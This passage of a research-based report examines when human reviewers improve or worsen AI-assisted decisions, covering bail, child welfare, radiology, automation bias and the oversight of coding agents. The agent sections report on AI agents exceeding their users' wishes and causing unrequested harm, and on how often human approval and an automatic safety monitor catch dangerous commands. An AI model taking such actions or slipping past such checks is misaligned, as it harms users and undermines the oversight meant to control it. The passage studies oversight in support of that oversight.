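Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear effect only in the top band, where dropping a report required a supervisor's approval. Screeners still sent 57% of the reports wrongly placed in this band for investigation, compared with 66% of all reports in the band.

The study has the same gap as the bail data, because nobody learns what an investigation would have found in a family the county never visited. It also measures something narrower than the bail study does, because its benchmark was the score the tool should have produced. The results show that people can make up for a broken algorithm, but not whether the screeners would have improved on a working one.

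### Radiologists who disagreed with an AI

In a more recent case, radiologists at Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York, used an AI to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. They overrode the AI in about 2% of more than 32,000 scans and were right nearly nine times in ten, according to the World Economic Forum's article *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*. The study appeared in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2026.

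*AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that the AI and the radiologist agreed on 97.8% of 32,501 scans. Chest specialists reviewed the disagreements and sided with the radiologist in 88.7% of them, so the radiologist was right on roughly 620 scans and the AI on roughly 80. Radiologists were right 85.6% of the time when they rejected an alert and 89.8% of the time when they reported a clot that the AI had not flagged.

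This is a large net gain, but "overrode" is a little too strong, because the study counted disagreements between the AI's output and the radiologist's report, and a radiologist can disagree with an alert without having considered it carefully. The specialists reviewed only the disagreements, so the results leave out any clot that both the AI and the radiologist missed.

The result also depends on the specialists' verdicts. *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* (Carey, 2024) reports that when the team presented the study at a conference in 2024, the AI was right in 23% of the disagreements, twice the final figure for the same number of scans. The radiologists were right much more often than the AI in both versions.

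Radiologists at other hospitals may not be right as often. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* (2023) compared an AI with the original radiology reports on 3,316 scans for the same condition. The radiologists missed 60 clots, while the AI missed 23 and raised fewer false alarms. Always siding with the radiologist over the AI in that hospital would have made the results worse.

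At the other extreme, *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (2026) describes an AI that differed from the radiologist's report in 546 of 650 examinations. A specialist agreed with the original report in all but two of those 546. This result reflects the AI's performance more than the radiologists' skill at overriding. An 89% success rate is likewise specific to the radiologists and tool studied.

How often people override an AI may change over time, even in one place. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at one health system before and after it introduced an AI that flags pulmonary embolism. They rejected 30% of its alerts in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the alerts were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them so carefully, and the data can't distinguish between the two. Some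 radiologists rejected half of the alerts and others accepted nearly all of them, so at least some must have been overriding too much or too little.

### What the reviewers could see

The bail judges, the screeners and the Northwell radiologists all had the power to overrule an algorithm. Their working conditions were very different.

| | Bail judges | Child-welfare screeners | Northwell radiologists |
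|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer had beyond the AI's output | A report with some extra details | The phone call and the correct records | The full scan |
| What they had to get right | What a defendant would do in future | Whether a child's situation needed investigating | Whether a clot was there |
| Chance to learn | Little, because a defendant who misbehaved usually came before another judge | Experience of deciding without a score | Specialists reviewed disagreements |

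The radiologists had the easiest kind of question to review, because a clot is either in the scan or not, and they had the evidence in front of them. De-Arteaga and colleagues similarly distinguish diagnosis, where people can in principle see the truth, from predictions about future behaviour, where everyone will often be wrong. If a defendant fails to appear in court, that doesn't prove the release was a mistake.

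The screeners were also making a kind of prediction, but they could assess the case independently of the tool. They could hear the caller's concerns and look up the family's history in a system the fault hadn't affected. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who start work after such a tool is introduced would develop the same ability.

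The judges had a few extra facts on paper and little opportunity to find out which of them mattered. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback about defendants who went on to misbehave. This could help, but judges would also need to hear about defendants who behaved well. Otherwise, the feedback might simply make them more cautious, as the unrelated violent cases did.

### Do overrides make outcomes fairer?

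Overrides have narrowed racial gaps in some places and widened them in others.

In the bail study, about a third of the judges had a smaller racial gap than the algorithm. This gap is the difference in release rates between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave. More accurate judges also tended to be fairer, and there was no sign that the less accurate judges had sacrificed accuracy to treat people more equally.

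#### Exceptions in Kentucky

Evidence from Kentucky shows how unequal exceptions can arise. Judges there already had access to a prediction of each defendant's risk. In June 2011, the state also began recommending that they set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The method of calculating risk stayed the same, so *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) could separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction. It used high-risk defendants as the comparison group because their recommendation didn't change.

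Decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Some of this increase may have come from the prediction, because the new policy also required judges to consider the prediction, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

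Albright's explanation is that judges who follow official advice can share the blame if a defendant commits a crime after release. The results are consistent with this, but they don't show what the judges were thinking. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) provide similar evidence in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*. They found that judges became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the judges faced re-election, while misconduct hardly changed. Judges may therefore override or comply for reasons unrelated to the defendant.

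Kentucky's judges didn't extend the new leniency equally. Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), as summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that the racial gap in incarceration grew after the change. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. Among defendants rated low or moderate risk, judges also overrode the algorithm more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. The recommendations applied the same rule to everyone, but the gap widened because judges made exceptions unequally.

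#### Experiments with risk scores

Ben Green and Yiling Chen's *Disparate Interactions* (2019) reports online experiments in which members of the public predicted how risky defendants were. Some saw an algorithm's score first, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone. The score also tended to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants.

Their 2021 experiment, with 2,140 participants, tested both decisions and predictions. Seeing a risk score made people put more weight on risk when deciding whom to detain, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. An accurate score can therefore change how people weigh risk against other concerns, such as a defendant's liberty. The participants weren't judges and their decisions didn't send anyone to jail, so the size of the effect in a real court could be quite different.

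#### A smaller gap in child welfare

Allegheny County is again the more encouraging example. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the investigation rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children after the tool was introduced. A later study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), covers four years of decisions in the same county. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, but the workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for things the algorithm handled badly.

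A smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer, because if more children in one group really were in danger, equal rates would leave some of them without help. But the records behind the score partly reflect how often a family has dealt with public agencies, and workers can reasonably discount that.

#### When reviewers follow biased advice

Human reviewers can fail to correct an AI's bias because they follow its recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 online participants to choose between job applicants, with and without recommendations from a simulated AI. Participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI favoured one race, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The recommendations sometimes influenced even participants who thought them poor.

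Those participants weren't professional recruiters, and the applicants were equally well qualified, which left little else to base a choice on. But applicants on real shortlists are often equally well qualified too. An employer who relies on reviewers to remove bias assumes that they will notice a pattern across many applicants while looking at a few at a time.

#### Overrides that nobody records

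Official override rates can also miss much of the influence people have on decisions. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people who work with pretrial risk tools in the United States, many of them in Virginia. Pretrial officers there can formally override a recommendation if they give written reasons, but they also influence the score when they enter the facts. For example, they enter whether a defendant has a job, and one officer argued that 20 hours of work a week should count even if the person had no tax documents to prove it.

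This may be a sensible reading of the question, since steady work might matter more than paperwork. It also means two identical defendants can get different scores from different officers. The judge sees only the score, and a later study of overrides would attribute the officer's decision to the algorithm.

### Conditions for a useful override

No study has varied all of these working conditions separately, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that evidence on when judges' overrides help is still limited. But the successful cases have some things in common.

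The reviewers had their own information about the case. This can be a fact the AI never received, such as a caller's description of a child, or the original evidence, which the AI may have misread. A summary of the AI's inputs is much less useful. The reviewers also knew how to interpret what they saw, from training or long experience making the decision themselves.

Reviewers who improved decisions disagreed for reasons that were relevant to the question they had to decide. A missing telephone number and last week's violent crime were poor reasons because they were weak evidence of whether this defendant would come to court. Fairness also requires reviewers to accept the same reason for everyone, so a judge who makes an exception for one defendant because of a steady job should do the same for another who has one.

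How often people override recommendations is a poor guide to whether their overrides improve decisions. Angelova and colleagues cite a hiring study in which the managers who most often overrode a job test hired worse employees. In their own study, however, judges whose overrides improved decisions overrode as often as judges whose overrides did not. Telling all the judges to override less would also have restrained those who were improving decisions.

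The recruiter in the opening example overrode a score of 40% after rereading the applicant's answers. If the software had misinterpreted an answer, the recruiter could correct a real mistake, as the screeners could. If it had interpreted the answers correctly, the recruiter had only a different impression of the same text. A short phone call to the applicant would have been more likely to reveal a decisive fact that the software didn't have.

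## Why do reviewers miss AI errors, and what helps?

Reviewers miss AI errors mostly because they see the AI's answer before they form their own, and because checking every output seems a poor use of time when nearly all are right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an AI output without enough checking. It can lead a reviewer to act on a wrong output, or to overlook a problem because the system raised no alert. Several remedies reduce automation bias, but some also make people reject correct advice.

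The effect can be very large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after being shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
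|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A hospital would probably not tolerate a product that was wrong this often, so we can't use these figures to estimate how many errors reviewers miss in practice. They do show that even very experienced people can follow bad advice on a familiar task. Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where the AI wrongly marked some normal brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable either way. Each group made only 30 ratings with the AI and 30 without.

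### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) measured it with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's output and could then change it.

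The AI gave a confidence level for every finding and put a red triangle beside those at 60% or above. A finding at 59% has almost the same evidence behind it as one at 61%, so a jump in the reporting rate at the threshold must come mainly from the triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Among those who made their own diagnosis before seeing the output, the figures were 25% and 40%.

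Seeing the AI's output from the start had less influence on whether radiologists reported findings that needed urgent care. When the AI flagged one of these, the two groups reported it about equally often (67% and 65%). For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% for radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start and 65% for those who did not. The radiologists may have looked harder when a mistake could kill the animal, but Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing their results.

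When the answer is a number, researchers can calculate how far a person moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate).

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with an AI at least two weeks later. The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement at a rate of about 7%. The study also measured how much weight the experts gave the AI's estimate. An expert who first estimates 30%, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 38% has moved 40% of the way to the AI's figure, which is a weight of 0.4. Using a related statistical model, the researchers put the experts' weight at 0.41.

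Anchoring also removes much of the benefit of a second opinion. In *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) modelled an algorithm that passes its top few options to a person, who picks one. If the person ranks the options independently, the two can find the best option more often together than either could alone, even when they are equally accurate, because their mistakes differ. If the algorithm's ranking influences the person's, they do worse together than alone. An employer could therefore show hiring managers a shortlist in random order, though real managers may not behave as this simplified model assumes.

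### Saving effort

People work less hard on a question when they expect the AI to have answered it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 online participants to look at photographs of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. Their simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. On the questions it got wrong, people without AI help found the ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation. Most of those who could have found it themselves evidently didn't try.

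Fluent, confident language could plausibly make reviewers miss more AI errors by discouraging them from checking, but the studies in *Augmentation or erosion?* did not test this directly. Survey research cited in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) links more confidence in generative AI with less critical thinking, and more self-confidence with more critical thinking, but these are only correlations.

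### Rare errors and long queues

If an AI is wrong once in 100 cases, a reviewer who handles 40 cases a day will see about two errors a week. Attention fades long before the next error appears. Research cited by behavioralengineer in *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop* found that performance on monitoring tasks drops measurably within about 15 minutes, or five if the work is demanding.

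The AI company Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous requests from Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and can ask for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes sessions with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

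The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Tiredness explains only part of the result, because more than four in five approved the dangerous command even near the start.

A reviewer's judgement can also shift when errors or diseases become more or less common. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that radiologists unconsciously change their threshold for reporting cancer when an AI gives them a list with more cancers than usual.

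Deadlines can add to the problem. Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half of the images, and the weight participants gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Participants did not abandon correct judgements for wrong advice more often under the time limit, but when they did, their errors were larger. Other studies they cite found that people relied less on automation when short of time, so the effect probably depends on the task.

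Adding a second reviewer may not help either. behavioralengineer cites an experiment in which pairs of people who received no individual feedback noticed fewer automation failures than people working alone. Each member of a pair may have assumed the other was checking.

### Blame and lost skill

Reviewers may also follow an AI to avoid blame, since anyone who overrides a correct output has to explain the mistake as their own. Kentucky's bail judges may have done this. Office rules can also discourage overrides. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval before screeners could drop the highest-scoring reports. Such a rule prevents careless dismissals, but it also makes a justified override more work than agreeing with the AI.

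People may lose skill when they use AI regularly. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a colonoscopy study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of examinations done without AI afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so changes in patients or workload might account for some of the drop. If the loss of skill is real, it weakens any safeguard that depends on the reviewer's own judgement.

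### How one person can trust the AI too much and too little

Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), appropriate reliance requires people to distinguish correct from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

The same habit can produce both errors. Suppose a pathologist always moves 40% of the way towards the AI's estimate. She first estimates 50% tumour cells, the AI's estimate is 70%, and she settles on 58%. If the true figure is 70%, she moved too little and is 12 points too low. If her first estimate was right, she should not have moved at all and is now 8 points too high. To avoid both errors, she would have to vary the weight she gives the AI from case to case, and she can do that well only if she knows when it is reliable.

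Reviewers often weight the AI's advice according to how confident they are in their own judgment. In the pathology experiment, experts with more experience or more confidence in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI. A recruiter might therefore reject a correct AI score for a job she thinks she understands and accept a wrong one for a job she knows little about.

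It also matters whether reviewers answer before or after they see the AI's output. The veterinary radiologists who had already recorded a diagnosis changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's output, or 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed. They seem to have anchored on their own first answer instead of the AI's.

### Recording a judgement first

One remedy is to have reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues found that this reduced over-reliance but had a drawback.

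| | AI's output from the start | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Average time per image | About 190 seconds | About 190 seconds |

The first two rows cover only findings on which radiologists usually agree, because those have the most dependable correct answers. Diagnosing first gained four points when the AI was wrong and lost two when it was right. If *e* is the AI's error rate, overall accuracy improves only when

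4 × *e* > 2 × (1 − *e*),

which means that the AI must be wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings. At that rate, correcting one of its errors would have to be worth about eight times as much as keeping one of its correct answers. That could be true of a missed cancer, but probably not of most routine decisions. With so few radiologists, these small differences could also be chance.

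Radiologists who diagnosed first took no extra time on average, which surprised the researchers. But they found the AI less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) got a much better result with 130 people and two well-known logic puzzles. Participants without help scored 33%, those who could consult ChatGPT from the start scored 49%, and those invited to try alone first scored 67%. The last group also asked ChatGPT about twice as many questions, perhaps because they had realized while trying that the puzzles were harder than they looked. ChatGPT's answers were always right, so the experiment shows that a first attempt can reduce under-reliance, but not whether it protects people from bad advice.

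The puzzle solvers' scores rose from 38% to 67% once they had help, while the radiologists hardly changed their minds. One likely reason is that people can follow the solution to a puzzle and see that it is correct, whereas a confidence level beside an X-ray gives them no reasoning to check.

### Forcing a pause or a reason

"Cognitive forcing" features make people stop and think before they can accept an AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested three, which required participants to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then update. None worked clearly better than the others. When the AI was wrong, people in these groups found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. The share who followed the wrong suggestion fell from 64% to 48%.

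Yet accuracy across all questions was almost the same, at 57% with forcing and 56% without. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so it is possible to estimate roughly what happened on the rest:

- Without forcing: (56 − 0.25 × 8) ÷ 0.75 = 72%
- With forcing: (57 − 0.25 × 27) ÷ 0.75 = 67%

People who had to pause apparently also rejected more good advice, which cancelled most of the gain. They also rated the system as more complex. Even with the pause, they did worse than people without AI on the cases the AI got wrong.

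When reviewers have to answer a question, its content may matter more than the pause it creates. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, with deliberate errors in three. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to predict what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest answered no questions. Over-reliance was lowest with the assumptions question and highest with the "what if" question, although participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful. Neither differed significantly from having no question, and no version significantly changed how often people rejected good drafts.

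The statistical analyses also conflict. The assumptions group was the most accurate in the simple comparison, but the least accurate in a model that adjusted for individuals and tasks. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. They were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. An employer who adds a compulsory "reason for agreeing" box may therefore not improve decisions.

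### Explanations and confidence levels

An explanation helps when it makes the AI's answer easier to check. Across five studies with 731 participants, also cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. If hiring software explains a low score only as "low resourcefulness", the recruiter has nothing to check. A link to the sentence that lowered the score would let her see in seconds whether the software had misread it.

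Otherwise, an explanation can make the AI more persuasive. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes research in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions. Showing sources worked better, because it encouraged people to accept correct suggestions and discouraged them from accepting incorrect ones. But opening and reading a source takes time, and a reviewer in a hurry may treat its presence as proof. As the studies of feedback suggested, people may also need to learn how often a system's explanations are right.

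Letting the reviewer question the AI has similar risks. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites studies in which conversation led people to rely on the AI more appropriately than a fixed explanation did, and others in which it led people to accept wrong answers.

Showing reviewers the AI's confidence has had disappointing results. Buçinca and colleagues told some participants when the AI was unsure, but this made no significant difference. The veterinary radiologists saw an exact percentage for every finding, yet the red triangle still changed their answers. Words may work better than numbers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) cites research in which phrases expressing uncertainty reduced over-reliance. Any such display can also backfire if it isn't calibrated, because reviewers will look least closely at the errors the AI makes with confidence.

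### Training and smaller caseloads

The mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions, as a demonstration of a new product might. Training that includes known errors would give reviewers a more realistic idea of when the AI fails, and an organisation can plant similar errors to measure reviewers' performance. None of the experiments above compared people with and without such training. Experts would need time to prepare it, and too many errors could teach reviewers to reject good advice, so the training cases should include plenty of correct outputs.

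behavioralengineer recommends short review sessions, protected breaks and keeping the riskiest cases away from the end of the day. These are sensible precautions, but they cost money: halving each reviewer's caseload doubles the number of reviewers an organisation needs. The Claude Code test also suggests a limit to what they can achieve. If every session had been short, the testers might have caught 17% of the dangerous commands instead of 13.6%.

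More time per case doesn't necessarily help reviewers recognize the AI's errors either. When they had no time limit, the pathologists gave the AI less weight, but they didn't know which of its estimates were wrong.

### Overseeing AI agents

An AI agent can take dozens of steps to complete a task, and its user may have to review them as well as the result. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025 about how they oversee agents that write software. The developers described four kinds of work: setting limits beforehand, planning the task with the agent, watching it run and reviewing what it produced.

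The developers rarely watched an agent in real time. Most gave it small tasks that finished quickly. Correcting it halfway often failed, so one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Reviewing the finished code was also hard, because the developers hadn't written it and took longer to understand it. After every correction, they felt they had to read it all again in case the agent had changed something else.

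To cope, they used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

The last is the most worrying, because people then check least where they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Others were much stricter when the stakes were higher. A developer who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how that part worked.

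Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more material than anyone could review. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' company, and most of the tasks were small. Agents now work for much longer without stopping, which gives people even more to review.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. By August 2026, the company put the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. The test with dangerous commands is much better evidence on that question.

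Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. They may think harder about plans because these arrive less often and describe something they care about. But people also reject plans because they changed their minds or prefer another approach, so this figure doesn't show that they are good at finding errors in plans.

Frequent requests also lead people to stop reviewing altogether. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and users give it more autonomy as they gain experience. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

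### Approving every step or only the risky ones

The alternative is to let an agent work freely within agreed limits and pause only before doing something irreversible or exceeding those limits. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose such a design, in which developers declare in advance what the agents may do and where they must stop for a person's permission. The table compares the two approaches for an invented task with 200 steps, four of them risky.

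| | Approve every step | Approve only risky steps |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to read | 200 | 4 |
| Errors a person could stop | Any, with enough attention | Only those in steps the system recognises as risky |
| Likely way to fail | The person approves out of habit | The system treats a risky step as routine |
| Errors in routine steps | The person may catch them beforehand | Someone must find and undo them later |

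Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without asking, since developers can review and undo the edits. A second AI model checks most other actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or outside the agreed limits. The user gets involved if the agent asks for permission, or after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The automatic check therefore replaces most of the approvals, and the published results do not show how well people would review requests if they received only the risky ones.

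On the 1,053 dangerous commands, the automatic check blocked 937, or 89%. The testers refused only six that it had allowed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. In this test, the person added almost nothing. Anthropic was testing its own product. An automatic check can also do worse on less obvious cases. In the company's earlier evaluation, an older version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions.

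The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

For most long tasks, it is better for an agent to ask for approval only before risky steps, because hardly anyone reads 200 requests carefully. This doesn't hold for short tasks with serious consequences, and Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. An employer could apply the rule about risky steps to job applications by letting an agent sort files and draft letters without asking, since the employer can correct both, but requiring approval before it sends a rejection. The request should then show the applicant's answers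 and the letter, so that the manager can review them before deciding.

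## Which cases should go to a person?

A case should go to a person when that person is likely to decide it better than the AI, by enough to justify the review. Many systems use a simpler rule and send a case to a person when the AI's prediction is uncertain. In the hiring example, the manager would review only cases with scores between 45% and 55%, and the software would decide the rest.

The simple rule assumes that the AI makes most of its errors in cases where its confidence is low, and that people do better on those cases, but either assumption can be false.

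### Where the simple rule fails

Xu and colleagues ran into both problems in their study, where combining human and AI answers gained only 0.4 percentage points. They had GPT-5-mini answer each question 20 times and report its confidence, which they then calibrated. The model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On questions about detecting deception, its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

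People also struggled with the questions on which the model was least confident. On 122 of these, the most common human answer was right 28.4% of the time and the model's answer 37.7%, so sending them all to people would have made the results worse. At least one of the two answers was right on 53.3% of the questions, so people were right on some that the model got wrong, but the model's confidence couldn't be used to identify which ones. The participants were members of the public, and experts might have done better.

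Breast screening provides a more serious example of confident errors. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of an AI that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. Among cancers that radiologists found at screening, the older version gave the top score to 87.1% and the newer one to 93.5%. But both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one. Some interval cancers are invisible on the earlier scan, even to a radiologist, but a clinic that showed radiologists only the top-scoring scans would also miss any visible cancers among the rest.

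### Comparing the person with the AI

A better rule compares how well the person and the AI would do on the same case. If both kinds of error cost the same, a review is worthwhile when

(person's chance of being right − AI's chance of being right) × cost of an error > cost of the review.

Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of being right about a case, a reviewer has a 70% chance, and a review costs $10. If an error costs $200, the review saves $20 on average, so it is worth paying for. If an error costs $50, the review saves only $5, so the AI should decide. If the AI is 90% likely to be right and the reviewer 80%, a review makes an error more likely, so the AI should decide even if the review is free.

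If one kind of error is worse than another, the comparison should use the expected harm from errors instead of the chance of being right. If an AI clears a scan with a 10% probability of cancer, it has a 90% chance of being right, but the risk to the patient is large.

The hard part is estimating the person's chance of being right on each case. A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI overall may still be more accurate on some cases, so an average over all cases is not enough.

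### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured this in a fact-checking experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, latest version August 2026). Two of the three also worked on the radiology experiment.

They define *V*(*x*) as the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing a calibrated AI probability *x* that it is true. An AI deciding alone answers "true" when *x* is above 50% and "false" when it is below. Its chance of being right is therefore max(*x*, 1 − *x*), the larger of the two numbers. If *x* is 20%, for example, the AI answers "false" and is right 80% of the time. If accuracy is all that matters, a person should decide whenever *V*(*x*) exceeds max(*x*, 1 − *x*).

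To estimate *V*, the researchers had 1,501 American adults judge 30 statements each in July 2024. The statements came from a database built from Wikipedia, and about 65% of them were true. Participants saw a probability from GPT-4o, could search the web and earned a bonus for each correct answer. They also learned the right answer after every statement.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | Person shown this probability is right |
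|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People were more accurate than the AI when it gave a statement between about a 33% and a 69% chance of being true, and less accurate outside that range, where they could have matched the AI by copying its answer. They did worse mainly because they were overconfident. Of the statements they called definitely true, 16% were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight they gave the AI would add only 0.1. The radiologists, by contrast, gave the AI too little weight.

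Participants also put in less effort when the AI's prediction seemed certain. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's probability was 100% than when it was 50%.

#### Testing the routing rule

In September 2024, the researchers tested the resulting rule on 2,000 other people, who each judged statements under five arrangements. The table also shows the accuracy of the AI deciding everything.

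| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three AI probabilities, like a traffic light | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
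| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% |

Routing did better than having either people or the AI decide everything. It also cut the average time people spent per statement from 45 seconds to 20, counting the statements they never saw. People had the same AI advice in both cases.

Showing people the AI's probability on the routed cases added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. A reviewer learns little from a probability near 50%. Even the best statistical combination of the people's answers and the AI's probabilities would have reached only 75.3%, so routing achieved nearly all the available gain.

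These figures count only accuracy. Including the cost of review narrows the range of cases that should go to a person. At a probability of 50%, a person adds 12 points of accuracy, so a $1 review pays off if an error costs more than about $8. At 57%, a person adds 7 points, so an error would have to cost more than about $14.

An organisation that wants to copy this method should measure its reviewers' accuracy while they can see the AI's output, because their unaided accuracy can underestimate how well they do with it. Using people's unaided accuracy, Agarwal and colleagues would have predicted scores of 61% on statements the AI rated likely false and 74% on those it rated likely true. People who saw the traffic-light version of the AI's advice scored 73% and 78%.

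The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the AI words it or which other cases the AI has removed. This assumption is unlikely to hold exactly, but the predictions from the first stage were within 1.6 points of the results for all five arrangements.

### What changes when the AI improves

*V* describes people, so the researchers could combine it with a newer model's probabilities without rerunning the experiment. They did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which had web access.

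Sol alone classified 86.4% of statements correctly. The best routing rule would still send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. People added little because most of the statements routed to them were near the edge of the range where people were more accurate than the AI. If people decided every case with Sol's advice, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

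These are predictions based on how people behaved in 2024, and they assume that people would respond to a probability from Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. The researchers also checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

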